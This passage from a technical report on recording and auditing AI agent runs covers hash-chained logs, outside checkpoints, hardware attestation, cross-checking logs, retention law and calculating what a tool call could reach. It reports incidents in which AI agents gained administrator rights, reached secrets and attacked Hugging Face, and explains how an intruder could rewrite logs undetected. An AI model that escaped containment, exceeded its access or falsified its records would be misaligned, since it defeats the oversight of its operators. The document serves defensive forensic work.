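A separate record of the programs that ran could have exposed the false results, if the agents could not reach it. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that hosted their container by 9 July. So a recorder inside that machine would have been vulnerable too.

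### Hash chains and outside checkpoints

A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. This invented example uses three consecutive entries from run 318, with hashes shortened to four characters:

```
14:09:30  boundary v2, no sandbox  previous 3f9a  hash b27c
14:09:31  call 43, v2              previous b27c  hash 80e5
14:11:02  call 44, v1              previous 80e5  hash d416
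```

1. The logging software takes the text of the 14:09:30 entry, adds the hash of the entry before it, 3f9a, and computes a new hash, b27c.
2. It adds b27c to the entry for call 43 and computes 80e5.
3. It adds 80e5 to the entry for call 44 and computes d416. This hash now depends on all three entries and everything before them.

Someone might later change "no sandbox" to "sandboxed" to hide that call 43 could open the host's files. Anyone who recomputes the chain will then find that the changed entry's hash no longer matches b27c, the value stored with call 43.

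However, an intruder who controls the whole log can alter an entry and quickly recompute every later hash, so that the chain is consistent again. Digitally signing each entry doesn't prevent this if the signing key is on the same machine.

An outside checkpoint solves this problem. At 14:12, the logging software sends the latest hash, d416, to another party, such as a customer, an auditor or a public timestamping service. If an intruder then rewrites the log or deletes its last few entries, the chain will no longer contain d416, which reveals the change. The outside party needs to store only a short hash and its arrival time, and can't read the log from them.

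Entries written since the last checkpoint are still at risk. With hourly checkpoints, an intruder could rewrite almost an hour of entries undetected, and an agent can do a lot in that time. The logging software can send a checkpoint every minute with little overhead, and another whenever the boundary changes.

None of this shows whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness had recorded "sandboxed" at 14:09:30, the false entry would have received a valid hash like any other. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and modifying aider to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

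### Checking the software that writes the log

Hardware attestation provides evidence of which software wrote a log. The processor computes a hash of the software and produces a report that someone on another machine can check. This is mainly useful if the person relying on the log doesn't trust the company that runs the server.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a system called Omega that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it. Attestation in Omega works as follows:

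1. Before the virtual machine starts, the AMD processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor.
2. The monitor measures the rest of Omega's software as it loads, including the part that enforces policies on agents. Start-up continues only if the measurements of the firmware and the core platform match the expected values.
3. The graphics processor, an NVIDIA H100, provides a report on its own identity and firmware.
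4. The user sends a random number and receives the reports and measurements. The processor's report includes the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The user checks everything before sending any private data.
5. When an agent completes a task, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the measurements of the agent's code, the models and the provider's policy, and returns them to the user.

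An investigator could use these measurements to check which version of a policy applied to a task. Omega also logs each agent's start and end, its calls to models, tools and other agents, and every policy decision. Agents have no network access of their own, so they must make these calls through Omega. Omega numbers the log entries with a protected counter, which reveals any attempt to replace the log with an older copy.

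On a set of web tasks, the agent's turns took 7% longer on average with Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. These figures exclude the time needed for the measurements. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of these results. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

The tested prototype lacked two of Omega's main protections: the start-up checks and the hardware privilege levels that keep agents away from the monitor and the logging software. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would slow tasks by at most 0.03%. The performance figures may therefore be close to those of a complete system, but the tests don't show that such a system would keep an agent from reaching the log.

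Even with a complete system, users would have to trust the AMD and NVIDIA hardware and Omega's own software. Omega does not protect against physical attacks or against side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing. It also assumes that a component will keep working as intended after passing its check.

That last assumption matters because a measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it has flaws. OpenAI's package service would probably have passed attestation before the incident, since the agents exploited unknown flaws in genuine software. A proxy with an overly broad rule would also pass, although an investigator could at least use the measurement to see which rule it had loaded.

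### Testing whether a log is complete

An unaltered log can still lack important entries. Sequence numbers reveal entries lost by accident, but software that deliberately skips an event can give the next event the next number, so there is no gap.

Zhao proves that no check of an agent's log alone can show that the log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third, unapproved email but logs only the first two. The logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so any check of them alone must give the same result in both cases, although the company's claim is true only in the first.

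If every email has to pass through a mail gateway, the gateway's log can distinguish the two cases. Zhao recommends comparing the two logs in both directions, because the agent's log may omit emails that were delivered and include emails that never left.

Zhao's method determines whether the records support the claim that every email was approved, contradict it or are insufficient to decide. A single unapproved email is enough to contradict the claim if the log of approvals is complete, but supporting it requires evidence that covers every email.

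In the example of a firm whose agent emails documents, Zhao considers one email undecidable because the authorization server lost its log for that hour. The agent's log passes the signature and hash-chain checks even though it lacks one of the four emails the gateway recorded.

Zhao didn't run an agent for this example or test the method, and takes the result about the 28 falsified runs from Dai and colleagues. The paper's only experiment was on detecting agents whose configurations give them more privileges than their tasks need. Across 1,187 configurations, a set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration.

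Dai and colleagues tested completeness checks on real agent runs. Their sandbox kept a second log, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program checked this log and the harness's record against each other, ignoring certain text that a harness legitimately adds.

| Records tested | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
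|---|---|---|
| 28 runs in which aider wrote false records | 28 of 28 | Not tested |
| Runs with a second model, in five record formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 using only the exceptions chosen in advance |
| Runs with a third model, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The third test is the most convincing because the researchers could not adjust the rules after seeing the records. The comparison also flagged gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent.

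Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and the second log and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the second log. A stricter version that matched each logged sentence only once detected all 50 attempts in the next round, although it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

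The same approach would work for boundary records. Suppose a harness logs 212 commands, all inside the sandbox, while a recorder on the host logs 213, one of them outside. An investigator should look for the extra command even if the harness's log passes every hash check. The operator can also compare the policy revisions listed in the harness's log with those the proxy has loaded.

Mismatches can have causes other than tampering. Most transcripts from the OpenAI incident were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and Wijk and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to container resets. If the host recorder also logs resets, an investigator can explain many of these gaps.

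A second log can also be incomplete. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the harness never sent a run's final tool output back to the model, so the message log did not contain it. The process log recorded only the exit code, which shows whether a program reported success but not what it printed. An action that avoids both the harness and the second recorder leaves no entry in either log.

Both logs can also contain the same false information if they rely on the same source, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent records. When a harness was modified to report to both the model and the record that failed tests had passed, the false results also appeared in the log of messages. The exit codes, which the host had recorded independently, revealed the deception in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

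### When the agent controls the whole machine

One objection is that these precautions are useless once an agent has administrator rights on the host, because it can then change every log there and the programs that write them. OpenAI's agents gained such rights on 19 July, first on a host in the company's research infrastructure and then on the cluster it belonged to.

The objection is correct about logs that stay on the machine, but not about entries already sent to separate storage where the agent can't change them. The operator can give the host a credential that lets it add entries but not read, change or delete existing ones. An intruder who steals this credential can add false entries but can't alter what the host sent before the compromise.

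Separate storage provides little protection if the agent can obtain the storage administrator's credentials. Those credentials shouldn't be stored on the agent's host or in a secrets system the host can reach. OpenAI's agents gained access to authentication tokens for the company's secrets management service. OpenAI now warns that models may attack security controls themselves, and it recommends several independent controls for each security goal, which for logs would mean using separate administrator accounts.

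The timing of the off-machine copy also matters. OpenAI collected the contents of the agents' message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package service. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but they can't rule it out. If the package service had sent each entry to separate storage as it arrived, the investigators could have compared the two copies.

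After a compromise, the intruder can still stop the recorder or send false entries. The recorder can send a short signal every few seconds so that any interruption is visible. The storage system should add its own arrival time to each entry, because an intruder could otherwise backdate new entries to before the compromise. Investigators can then treat entries that arrived before the earliest possible compromise as more reliable and look for other evidence to confirm later ones.

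The proxy and the receiving service can provide that evidence if they run on other machines under other accounts. Dai and colleagues used a similar arrangement in the test with fixed rules. The two programs that wrote the second log had separate database accounts, and each run could reach the outside only through a logging proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy in any of the 84 runs. The second log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it was used to check, but it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each version.

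With this arrangement, the operator could still rewrite both logs, which matters if a customer or regulator has reason to doubt it. A copy held by another company can help. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the second log exactly. The provider's copies cover only these calls, so an outsider checking the sandbox settings or network rules would need checkpoints of the two logs from the time of the run.

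## How long to keep boundary records, and who may see them

A boundary record can only help an investigation if it still exists when somebody discovers the incident, which may be months after the run. But a company that keeps these records also has to protect them, because they can contain personal data and show where its systems are weak.

### Testing a retention period against a real case

Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, all of January's would have been gone by early March, and with a six-month limit they would have been gone by the end of July. A nine-month limit would have kept them all until at least 1 October.

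Other delays in 2026 were shorter. OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in about eight weeks after its agents first reached the internet. AISI's security team noticed its agents' behaviour after three days. These cases probably understate the usual delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

Questions about a run can come up long afterward, for instance when researchers publish a kernel flaw that was present at the time. Two years is therefore a reasonable default for keeping boundary records, although nobody has tested that figure. The record of a credential should be kept until two years after the credential stops working. Otherwise, a key with no expiry date could still work after the only record of who had it is deleted.

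### What Ezell and colleagues recommend

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They don't propose a fixed number of days. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

The January incident shows a weakness in this approach, because nobody extends the period for an incident that nobody has noticed. Their suggestion to keep logs longer from the start in riskier settings works better here. Such settings include when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account or views material about weapons. Hacking tests would fit this list. Logging software could also use boundary records to mark a transcript for longer storage automatically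 if the run has open internet access or a credential that can change production data.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report would contain the exact model and system version, redacted logs, and a description of each tool, including whether it required a key or login. Investigators would receive fuller logs and the history of changes to the model and harness on request. If an incident is severe enough, they might also examine the harness code or the model itself, for example on the developer's premises.

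A boundary record could follow the same pattern. The incident report would state that the agent had open internet access and could edit tickets, and the full network rules and credential records would be available on request.

### Zero data retention

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company does not store their data by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation of an incident may then be impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility criteria could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. This is a sensible precaution, but an approved customer's agent can still delete a database by mistake.

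Even with zero retention by the model's developer, a customer who runs the agent on its own machines can keep the sandbox profile, network decisions and credential records. These don't need to contain prompts or the model's answers. An investigator could use them to work out what the agent was able to reach, even without a transcript of what it did.

Keeping boundary records is harder if the AI company also runs the sandbox, because the customer may have no other source for them. The contract should specify whether zero retention applies to these records, and the customer should export them before the company deletes its copy.

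### The cost of storing and reading the records

Ezell and colleagues list storage costs among the reasons developers delete logs early. Text costs little to store. The table assumes 1,000 runs a day, each with 10,000 tool calls and a transcript of five million tokens, or about 20 megabytes. It also assumes a storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month and no compression.

| Record | Size per run | Total after two years | Monthly cost by then |
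|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary versions and a hash for each call | 344 KB | 251 GB | $5 |
| A short event for each call | 4.5 MB | 3.3 TB | $66 |
| Full transcript | 20 MB | 14.6 TB | $292 |

Boundary records take up less than a fiftieth as much space as transcripts, but a company that runs this many agents could easily afford to store both. Screenshots, logs of every network connection and logs of every opened file would add much more data.

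Reading transcripts is far more expensive than storing them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate the OpenAI incident, or roughly $300 for each of their 1,300 transcripts, though the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing the agents' message board. At the sizes and price assumed here, storing those transcripts would cost less than a dollar a month. Searching the boundary records could reduce the reading cost by showing which transcripts matter.

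### What the law requires

For "high-risk" systems, the EU AI Act requires companies to log events, keep the logs and report incidents. This category covers certain uses, such as biometric identification, and safety components of some regulated products. Many coding agents fall outside it.

| Duty | Article | Who must comply | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
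| Keep logs | 19 | Providers | At least six months | The same dates |
| Keep logs | 26 | Deployers, meaning organisations that use the system | At least six months, for logs they control | The same dates |
| Report | 73 | Providers | Usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's logging and retention duties, which had been due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply first to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and later to regulated products.

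The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to help monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The *12 records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical, non-binding recommendations.

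None of the four articles mentions sandboxes, network rules or credentials. One company could reasonably argue that widening a network rule is an event relevant to risk and belongs in the log, while another could log only inputs and outputs and believe it complied.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. A guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces Article 19, which sets the same minimum for providers. Both articles require a period suited to the system's purpose, so six months is not always enough. Both also allow other laws to set different rules, particularly on personal data. A company that always deleted its logs after six months would have failed the January test.

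The minimum is also much shorter than the period in which a company may have to defend itself. For systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty. It can order a company to retain data, but the order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets shorter reporting deadlines for some incidents, including ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restoring a machine without first saving a copy could break this rule.

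The reporting duty has applied since August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* reports that signatories must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of safety and risk management for at least ten. It is unclear whether those records would include the settings of a single agent run. According to the law firm act legal's summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to document relevant information before an incident occurs because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of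 one.

California and New York also have laws requiring large developers of frontier models to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A developer could struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline if it still has to work out which of its runs had internet access.

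### Reasons to keep less

Boundary records can identify people even without a transcript. Dana's name appears in a credential record, her username appears in a file path, and the times of her agent's runs suggest when she was working. The AI Act does not override EU data protection law, so a company still needs a legal basis for keeping this personal data and has to delete it once it is no longer needed.

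The logging software can replace each name with a code and store the list matching names to codes separately, under a different encryption key. The codes should be random, because hashed names are easy to guess. Keeping the list separate also lets the company erase a person's name without changing the log, whereas removing a log entry would break the hash chain. However, investigators need permission to look up a name, which takes time, and once the name is erased they can no longer look up whom the agent was acting for. The remaining details may still identify the person, so the company can't assume the log is anonymous.

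A sandbox image or a list of internal servers can reveal trade secrets about how a company builds its products. The company can protect these details by redacting them before it shares the records, provided it keeps the originals and marks what kind of information it removed. But redaction takes staff time, and the company choosing what to remove may be the one under investigation. In AI Office proceedings, the European Union lets companies see the case file on negotiated terms that protect business secrets.

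A complete set of boundary records shows which machines run old kernels, which sandboxes expose control sockets and which credentials can change production data, so an intruder who copied the records could use them to choose what to attack first.

To reduce this risk, the everyday log can contain only hashes of the profiles and rules, while the originals sit in a restricted store. Encrypting network, file and credential records with separate keys limits what one stolen key exposes. But some searches need the originals. To find all runs on a vulnerable kernel, for example, an investigator has to open the profiles, so someone with the right key has to be available, perhaps in the middle of the night. If the company loses a key, it can no longer read the originals encrypted with it.

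Old records are less dangerous than current ones if the company has since changed its settings, so it can restrict the current records most tightly and still keep the old ones for two years. Deleting old records early would do little to stop an attacker who can read the live configuration.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

When OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face incident, the two sides had to agree on what the researchers could see and publish. The researchers, Wijk and colleagues, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published their findings on 26 August.

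| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, of which the original plan covered two |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
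| Systems | No direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, and no use of the main model involved |
| Payment | None, apart from free API credits |
| Publication | The right to describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

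The additional visits made a large difference. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, including some they already had. To test the coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

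The redactions seem to have done limited damage. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so outside readers have less evidence to check. The investigators stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

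In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only a narrow period. Forlini also criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out the prompt it gave the agents, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's. The missing prompt matters because it would show what OpenAI had told the agents about their limits. Wijk and colleagues do describe part of the instructions, which restricted each agent to one specified vulnerability in its target.

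A more basic limit is that neither of the investigators' two main sources was a record of the agents' network rules or credentials. The investigators could study what the agents did and why, but they had little basis for independently estimating what else the agents could have reached. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

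Future agreements of this kind should cover the boundary records for every run in the period, including runs the company doesn't consider relevant. The company could provide coded names and let investigators read the sensitive originals on its premises. Investigators would also need the exact time of each tool call.

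## Working out what a tool call could reach

An investigator who has every boundary record for a tool call still has to combine them. The network rules may show that the call's code could connect to a database, but the investigator needs the credential record to tell whether the code could delete anything there. The code may also have been able to reach other systems through the database. Indirect routes like this are easy to overlook, so it helps to follow a fixed method.

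### Reach as a set of pairs

A tool call's reach at a given time is the set of all pairs of a resource and an operation that the call's code could then perform on it, such as a customer table and "read". The operation matters because a deleted table has to be restored from a backup, while a copied one may mean notifying the customers.

A pair is directly reachable if two conditions hold at that time:

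1. A path was open, meaning that the file scope allowed the operation or the network rules allowed a connection to the resource.
2. The code held any authority that the operation required.

*CreepScope* (2026) suggests checking active tokens, the state of the policy software, delegated credentials and cached sessions to establish what authority the code held. Cached sessions are easy to miss because a service may keep a session open after the token that started it has expired.

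The investigator then adds the indirect pairs. A reachable service may use its own connections and permissions for the agent. A readable file may contain a key, which adds the key's permissions wherever a path is open. Each new pair can make others possible, so the investigator repeats the step:

```
R0(t) = the pairs directly reachable at time t
R1(t) = R0(t) + the pairs that R0(t) makes possible at time t
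R2(t) = R1(t) + the pairs that R1(t) makes possible at time t
...
Stop when a round adds nothing. The last set is the reach, R(t).
```

The calculation always ends, because the number of pairs is finite and no round removes any.

A list of the agent's tools can't replace the list of pairs. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, inventoried one coding agent from the inside. Only 30% of its tools were visible at the start of a session, but the agent could already produce every effect in the inventory because it had a command line. Removing every tool named for an effect still left 5 of 10 effects reachable through the command line.

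### Existing methods for the same calculation

Security researchers have used this kind of calculation for decades to build attack graphs, which show how an intruder could move through a network one step at a time. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes software that stores each machine's settings, the firewall rules and the known software flaws as facts, then applies general rules to derive new facts. One rule is that an intruder who can run code on a machine can use any connection the network allows from it. In the paper's example, the software finds a route from the internet to a web server, then to a file server, then to a workstation that loads its programs from the file server. The reasoning took about 16 seconds for a network of 2,000 machines on a desktop computer of the time.

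*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, an Amazon tool that analyzes network reachability without sending packets. It combines a logical description of Amazon's network components with a snapshot of a customer's settings. An investigator could therefore use the same approach for a sandbox that no longer exists, as long as somebody saved its settings. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a related tool for permissions that translates access policies into logical formulas and checks their properties.

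For a single sandbox with a few dozen pairs, a spreadsheet may be enough. The hard part is knowing what each connected service can do. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on cloud security investigations, notes that trust between accounts extends beyond the account being inspected. Any single interface may therefore miss the most important links.

### Why reach has to be calculated for a particular time

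*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) explains that many attack graphs assume an intruder never gives up a privilege once obtained. This assumption keeps the graph small, but it doesn't suit agents, whose tokens expire and whose sandboxes disappear. The investigator should recalculate what a tool call could reach each time the boundary changes, carrying forward only what the code could have kept, such as the contents of a file or a copy of a key. The investigator should also check whether each kept key was still valid and whether a path was open.

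Combining every permission from a whole run overstates what a tool call could reach, because some of those permissions may never have been in force at the same time. For example, if a database token expired at 10:10 and the network rules first allowed access to the database at 10:20, the agent could never use the two together.

Using the settings from a single moment can underestimate what a tool call could reach. Takashita gives an example with four machines whose links alternate. At even steps, machine 0 is linked to 1, and 2 to 3. At odd steps, 0 is linked to 2, and 1 to 3. An inspection at an even step shows no path from machine 0 to machine 3, but data can travel from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

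The investigator should also save the links behind the result (who authorised whom), because the result alone can't show what happens when somebody withdraws a permission. *ResidualAuth* (2026) compares a case where an owner authorises agents A and B with one where A also authorises B. Both cases give the same list of authorised agents, but if the owner then withdraws B's permission, B loses access only in the first, because in the second it still has A's authorisation.

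### Three possible answers

For each pair, the calculation should give one of three answers:

| Answer | When it applies | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The records show at least one complete route | Treat the resource as exposed |
| Not reachable under the recorded rules | The records are complete and show no route | Cross it off, but check again when somebody discloses a new flaw |
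| Undetermined | The answer depends on a missing record | Look for that record, and protect the resource in the meantime |

An investigator can classify each pair by running the calculation twice, first assuming that every missing record would have closed the routes it governs, then assuming that it would have opened them. A pair that appears in both runs is reachable, and one that appears in neither is not reachable under the recorded rules. A pair that appears only in the second run is undetermined.

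The database query language SQL similarly uses "unknown" for missing values, as a third value alongside true and false, as *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020) points out. Access-control languages usually follow the same principle. According to *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016), a condition on a missing attribute should not count as false by default.

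### Why a missing record must not count as "no"

If the log doesn't record a token, the agent may not have had one, or the entry may have been lost, like the approvals in Zhao's example.

Wrongly ruling out a key is also a more serious mistake than wrongly treating it as exposed, which only leads someone to replace it unnecessarily. A key that was wrongly ruled out may keep working for an intruder, and nobody will be looking for the problem. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* similarly warns that underestimating reach lowers the priority of the asset that matters most.

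Counting a missing record as "no" would also let someone make an incident look smaller by deleting records. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) describes the same weakness in systems that decide who may open a file. In its example, a company lets employees read confidential documents unless they also work for a competitor, so an employee who hides the second job gets access. The paper's solution is to work out every decision the missing information could have led to, and to grant access only if all of them are "allow". Investigators can do the same, ruling out a resource only if every possible version of the missing record would have kept it out of reach.

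Some tools give only two answers and default to the safer one when in doubt. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, for example, reports which outsiders could access a customer's resources. According to *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, in the rare cases where the service can't fully determine whether a policy grants access, it reports that the policy does. This is sensible for a routine warning, but a separate "undetermined" answer is more useful in an investigation because the investigator can see which record to look for.

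### A worked example

Suppose an agent in run 431 maintains the code of an online shop, and the operator later becomes suspicious of a script that it ran in call 17. The invented log contains these entries:

```
10:00  sandbox started; /work mounted for reading and writing
10:00  network revision 1: package mirror, code host
10:05  token tk-a310: write to repository "shop", expires 11:05
10:15  snapshot of /work, stored outside the sandbox
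10:20  network revision 2: revision 1 plus storage host
10:22  call 17: script starts
10:40  sandbox destroyed
```

The log has no end time for the script, so the investigator has to allow for it running until 10:40. The token was in an environment variable that the script could read. On this code host, write permission includes read permission. Every change to the repository starts an automatic build, which can update only a test website. The package mirror accepts requests without a credential. The investigator does not have the storage host's access rules or the mirror's own network rules.

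The direct pairs at 10:22 include reading and changing files in `/work`, reading the token, and requesting packages from the mirror. They also include changing the repository, because the code host was on the permitted list and the token was valid. The next round adds the test website, which the script could change through the build. Later rounds add nothing that the available records can confirm.

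| Resource and operation | Answer at 10:22 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Files in `/work`, read and write | Reachable | The folder was mounted with both rights |
| Token, copy | Reachable | The script could read the variable |
| Repository "shop", read and write | Reachable | Open path and valid token |
| Test website, change | Reachable | The build acts on changes to the repository |
| Package mirror, request packages | Reachable | Open path, no credential needed |
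| Storage host, connect | Reachable | Revision 2 permits it |
| Storage host, store files | Undetermined | Depends on the host's access rules |
| Other internet sites through the mirror | Undetermined | Depends on the mirror's network rules |
| Other repositories, write | Not reachable under the recorded rules | The token covers only "shop" |
| Other files on the host machine, read | Not reachable under the recorded rules | The sandbox did not include them |

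If the storage host accepts files from anyone, the script could have left a copy of the whole repository there. If the host requires an account key and the sandbox held none, the answer is "not reachable under the recorded rules", although the script could still have sent a small amount of data in the request itself. If another company runs the host, the investigator has to ask that company for the rules. A call that ended before 10:20 could not have reached the host.

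If the package mirror's firewall lets it contact only one public registry, a tool call can reach any package on that registry through it, but no other websites. If the mirror can connect to any address, the investigator also needs to know whether it only fetches packages or will forward other requests.

Restoring the snapshot would undo every change to `/work` since 10:15, including legitimate work from the seven minutes before the script started. It would not reverse changes to the repository or the test website, delete files from the storage host, or recover a copied token.

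Destroying the sandbox at 10:40 did not affect the copied token, because the code host checks the token and not the machine it came from. Anyone with a copy could use it until 11:05, 25 minutes later. The token was therefore exposed to the script for 43 minutes, only 18 of them before the sandbox was destroyed.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish a map of who gave authority to whom from a map of where information could travel. Working out what a tool call could reach requires both, because any route that carries data out of the sandbox can also carry a copied token and the authority it grants.

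Real services such as GitHub work much like this example. GitHub issues automated apps tokens that expire after one hour, and developers can restrict each token to particular repositories and permissions. If a developer doesn't specify any permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. So if the record of a token's scope is missing, the investigator can use the app's permissions as an upper limit on what the token allowed.

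### Removing one record at a time

The next table shows how the answers change if the log loses one record but a gap in its numbering reveals the loss. The two answers that were already undetermined stay undetermined.

| Missing record | What becomes undetermined | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sandbox | Files in `/work`, and every answer that was "not reachable" | The script may have run with no isolation and with other keys in view |
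| Network revision 2 | The repository, test website, package mirror and storage host, and every other outside address | The revision replaced the earlier rules, so it may have removed destinations as well as added them |
| Token | Every repository on the code host, the test website, and the end of the exposure | The token may have covered more, or less, than "shop" |
| Snapshot | Nothing about reach, but the operator no longer knows what a restore would undo | A snapshot doesn't limit access |
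| Start of call 17 | The repository, test website and storage host | The script may have finished before 10:05 |
| End of the sandbox | Everything the script could reach directly after 10:40 | The script may have kept running |
| Build settings | The test website, and anything else the build could change | The build may do nothing, or much more |

Losing the network revision does the most damage in this example, even though it added only one host. An investigator who relied on revision 1 instead would be assuming that nobody had removed anything from it.

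Other logs can fill some of these gaps. If the proxy recorded a successful connection to the storage host at 10:25, the host was reachable at that time, even if the record of the rules is missing. A refused connection is less informative, because a connection from another program or to another port might have succeeded.

A missing record is more dangerous when it leaves no gap in the log. If the log showed no sign that revision 2 had existed, the investigator would apply revision 1 and wrongly conclude that the storage host was not reachable, with no reason to doubt the answer. Crampton and Morisset found the same problem with attributes that can have several values. If a person lists one employer and hides another, the request looks complete. Their guarantee that hiding information never helps the requester holds only if the system receives either all the values of an attribute or none.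 An investigator likewise needs every revision of the network rules.

### When the calculated reach overstates the harm

The calculated reach of call 17 would be the same even if its script only counted the lines in a file. Reach describes what a call could have done, so it usually far exceeds the actual damage.

Evidence of whether a token was used can narrow the estimate. Suppose the code host's audit log is complete and shows no changes made with token tk-a310 between 10:22 and 11:05. Then nobody used the token to change the repository or, through it, the test website. The search has to continue until 11:05 because a copy of the token could still have been used in the 25 minutes after the sandbox ended. To find out whether somebody read the code, the search also has to cover read operations, which a log of changes doesn't record.

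A log of what a script did can sometimes make up for a missing record of what it could reach. If the proxy's log is complete and shows no connection to the storage host, the host's access rules aren't needed to assess the damage from this script. This only works if the script could not bypass the proxy or edit the log.

The investigator should record what a tool call could reach separately from the evidence of what it used. AWS makes this separation in its access analysis. It bases its findings about outside access on what the policies allow, without consulting the access logs, and uses the dates of last access in a separate analysis to find unused permissions. If an investigator removed the repository from the list of reachable resources because its log was empty, and the log later turned out to be incomplete, nobody would know to check the repository again.

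An operator with many incidents may also need to decide which to handle first. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives each service a weight and adds up the weights of all the services reachable from a compromised point. It then multiplies the total by the probability of that compromise:

expected impact = probability of compromise × total weight of the reachable services

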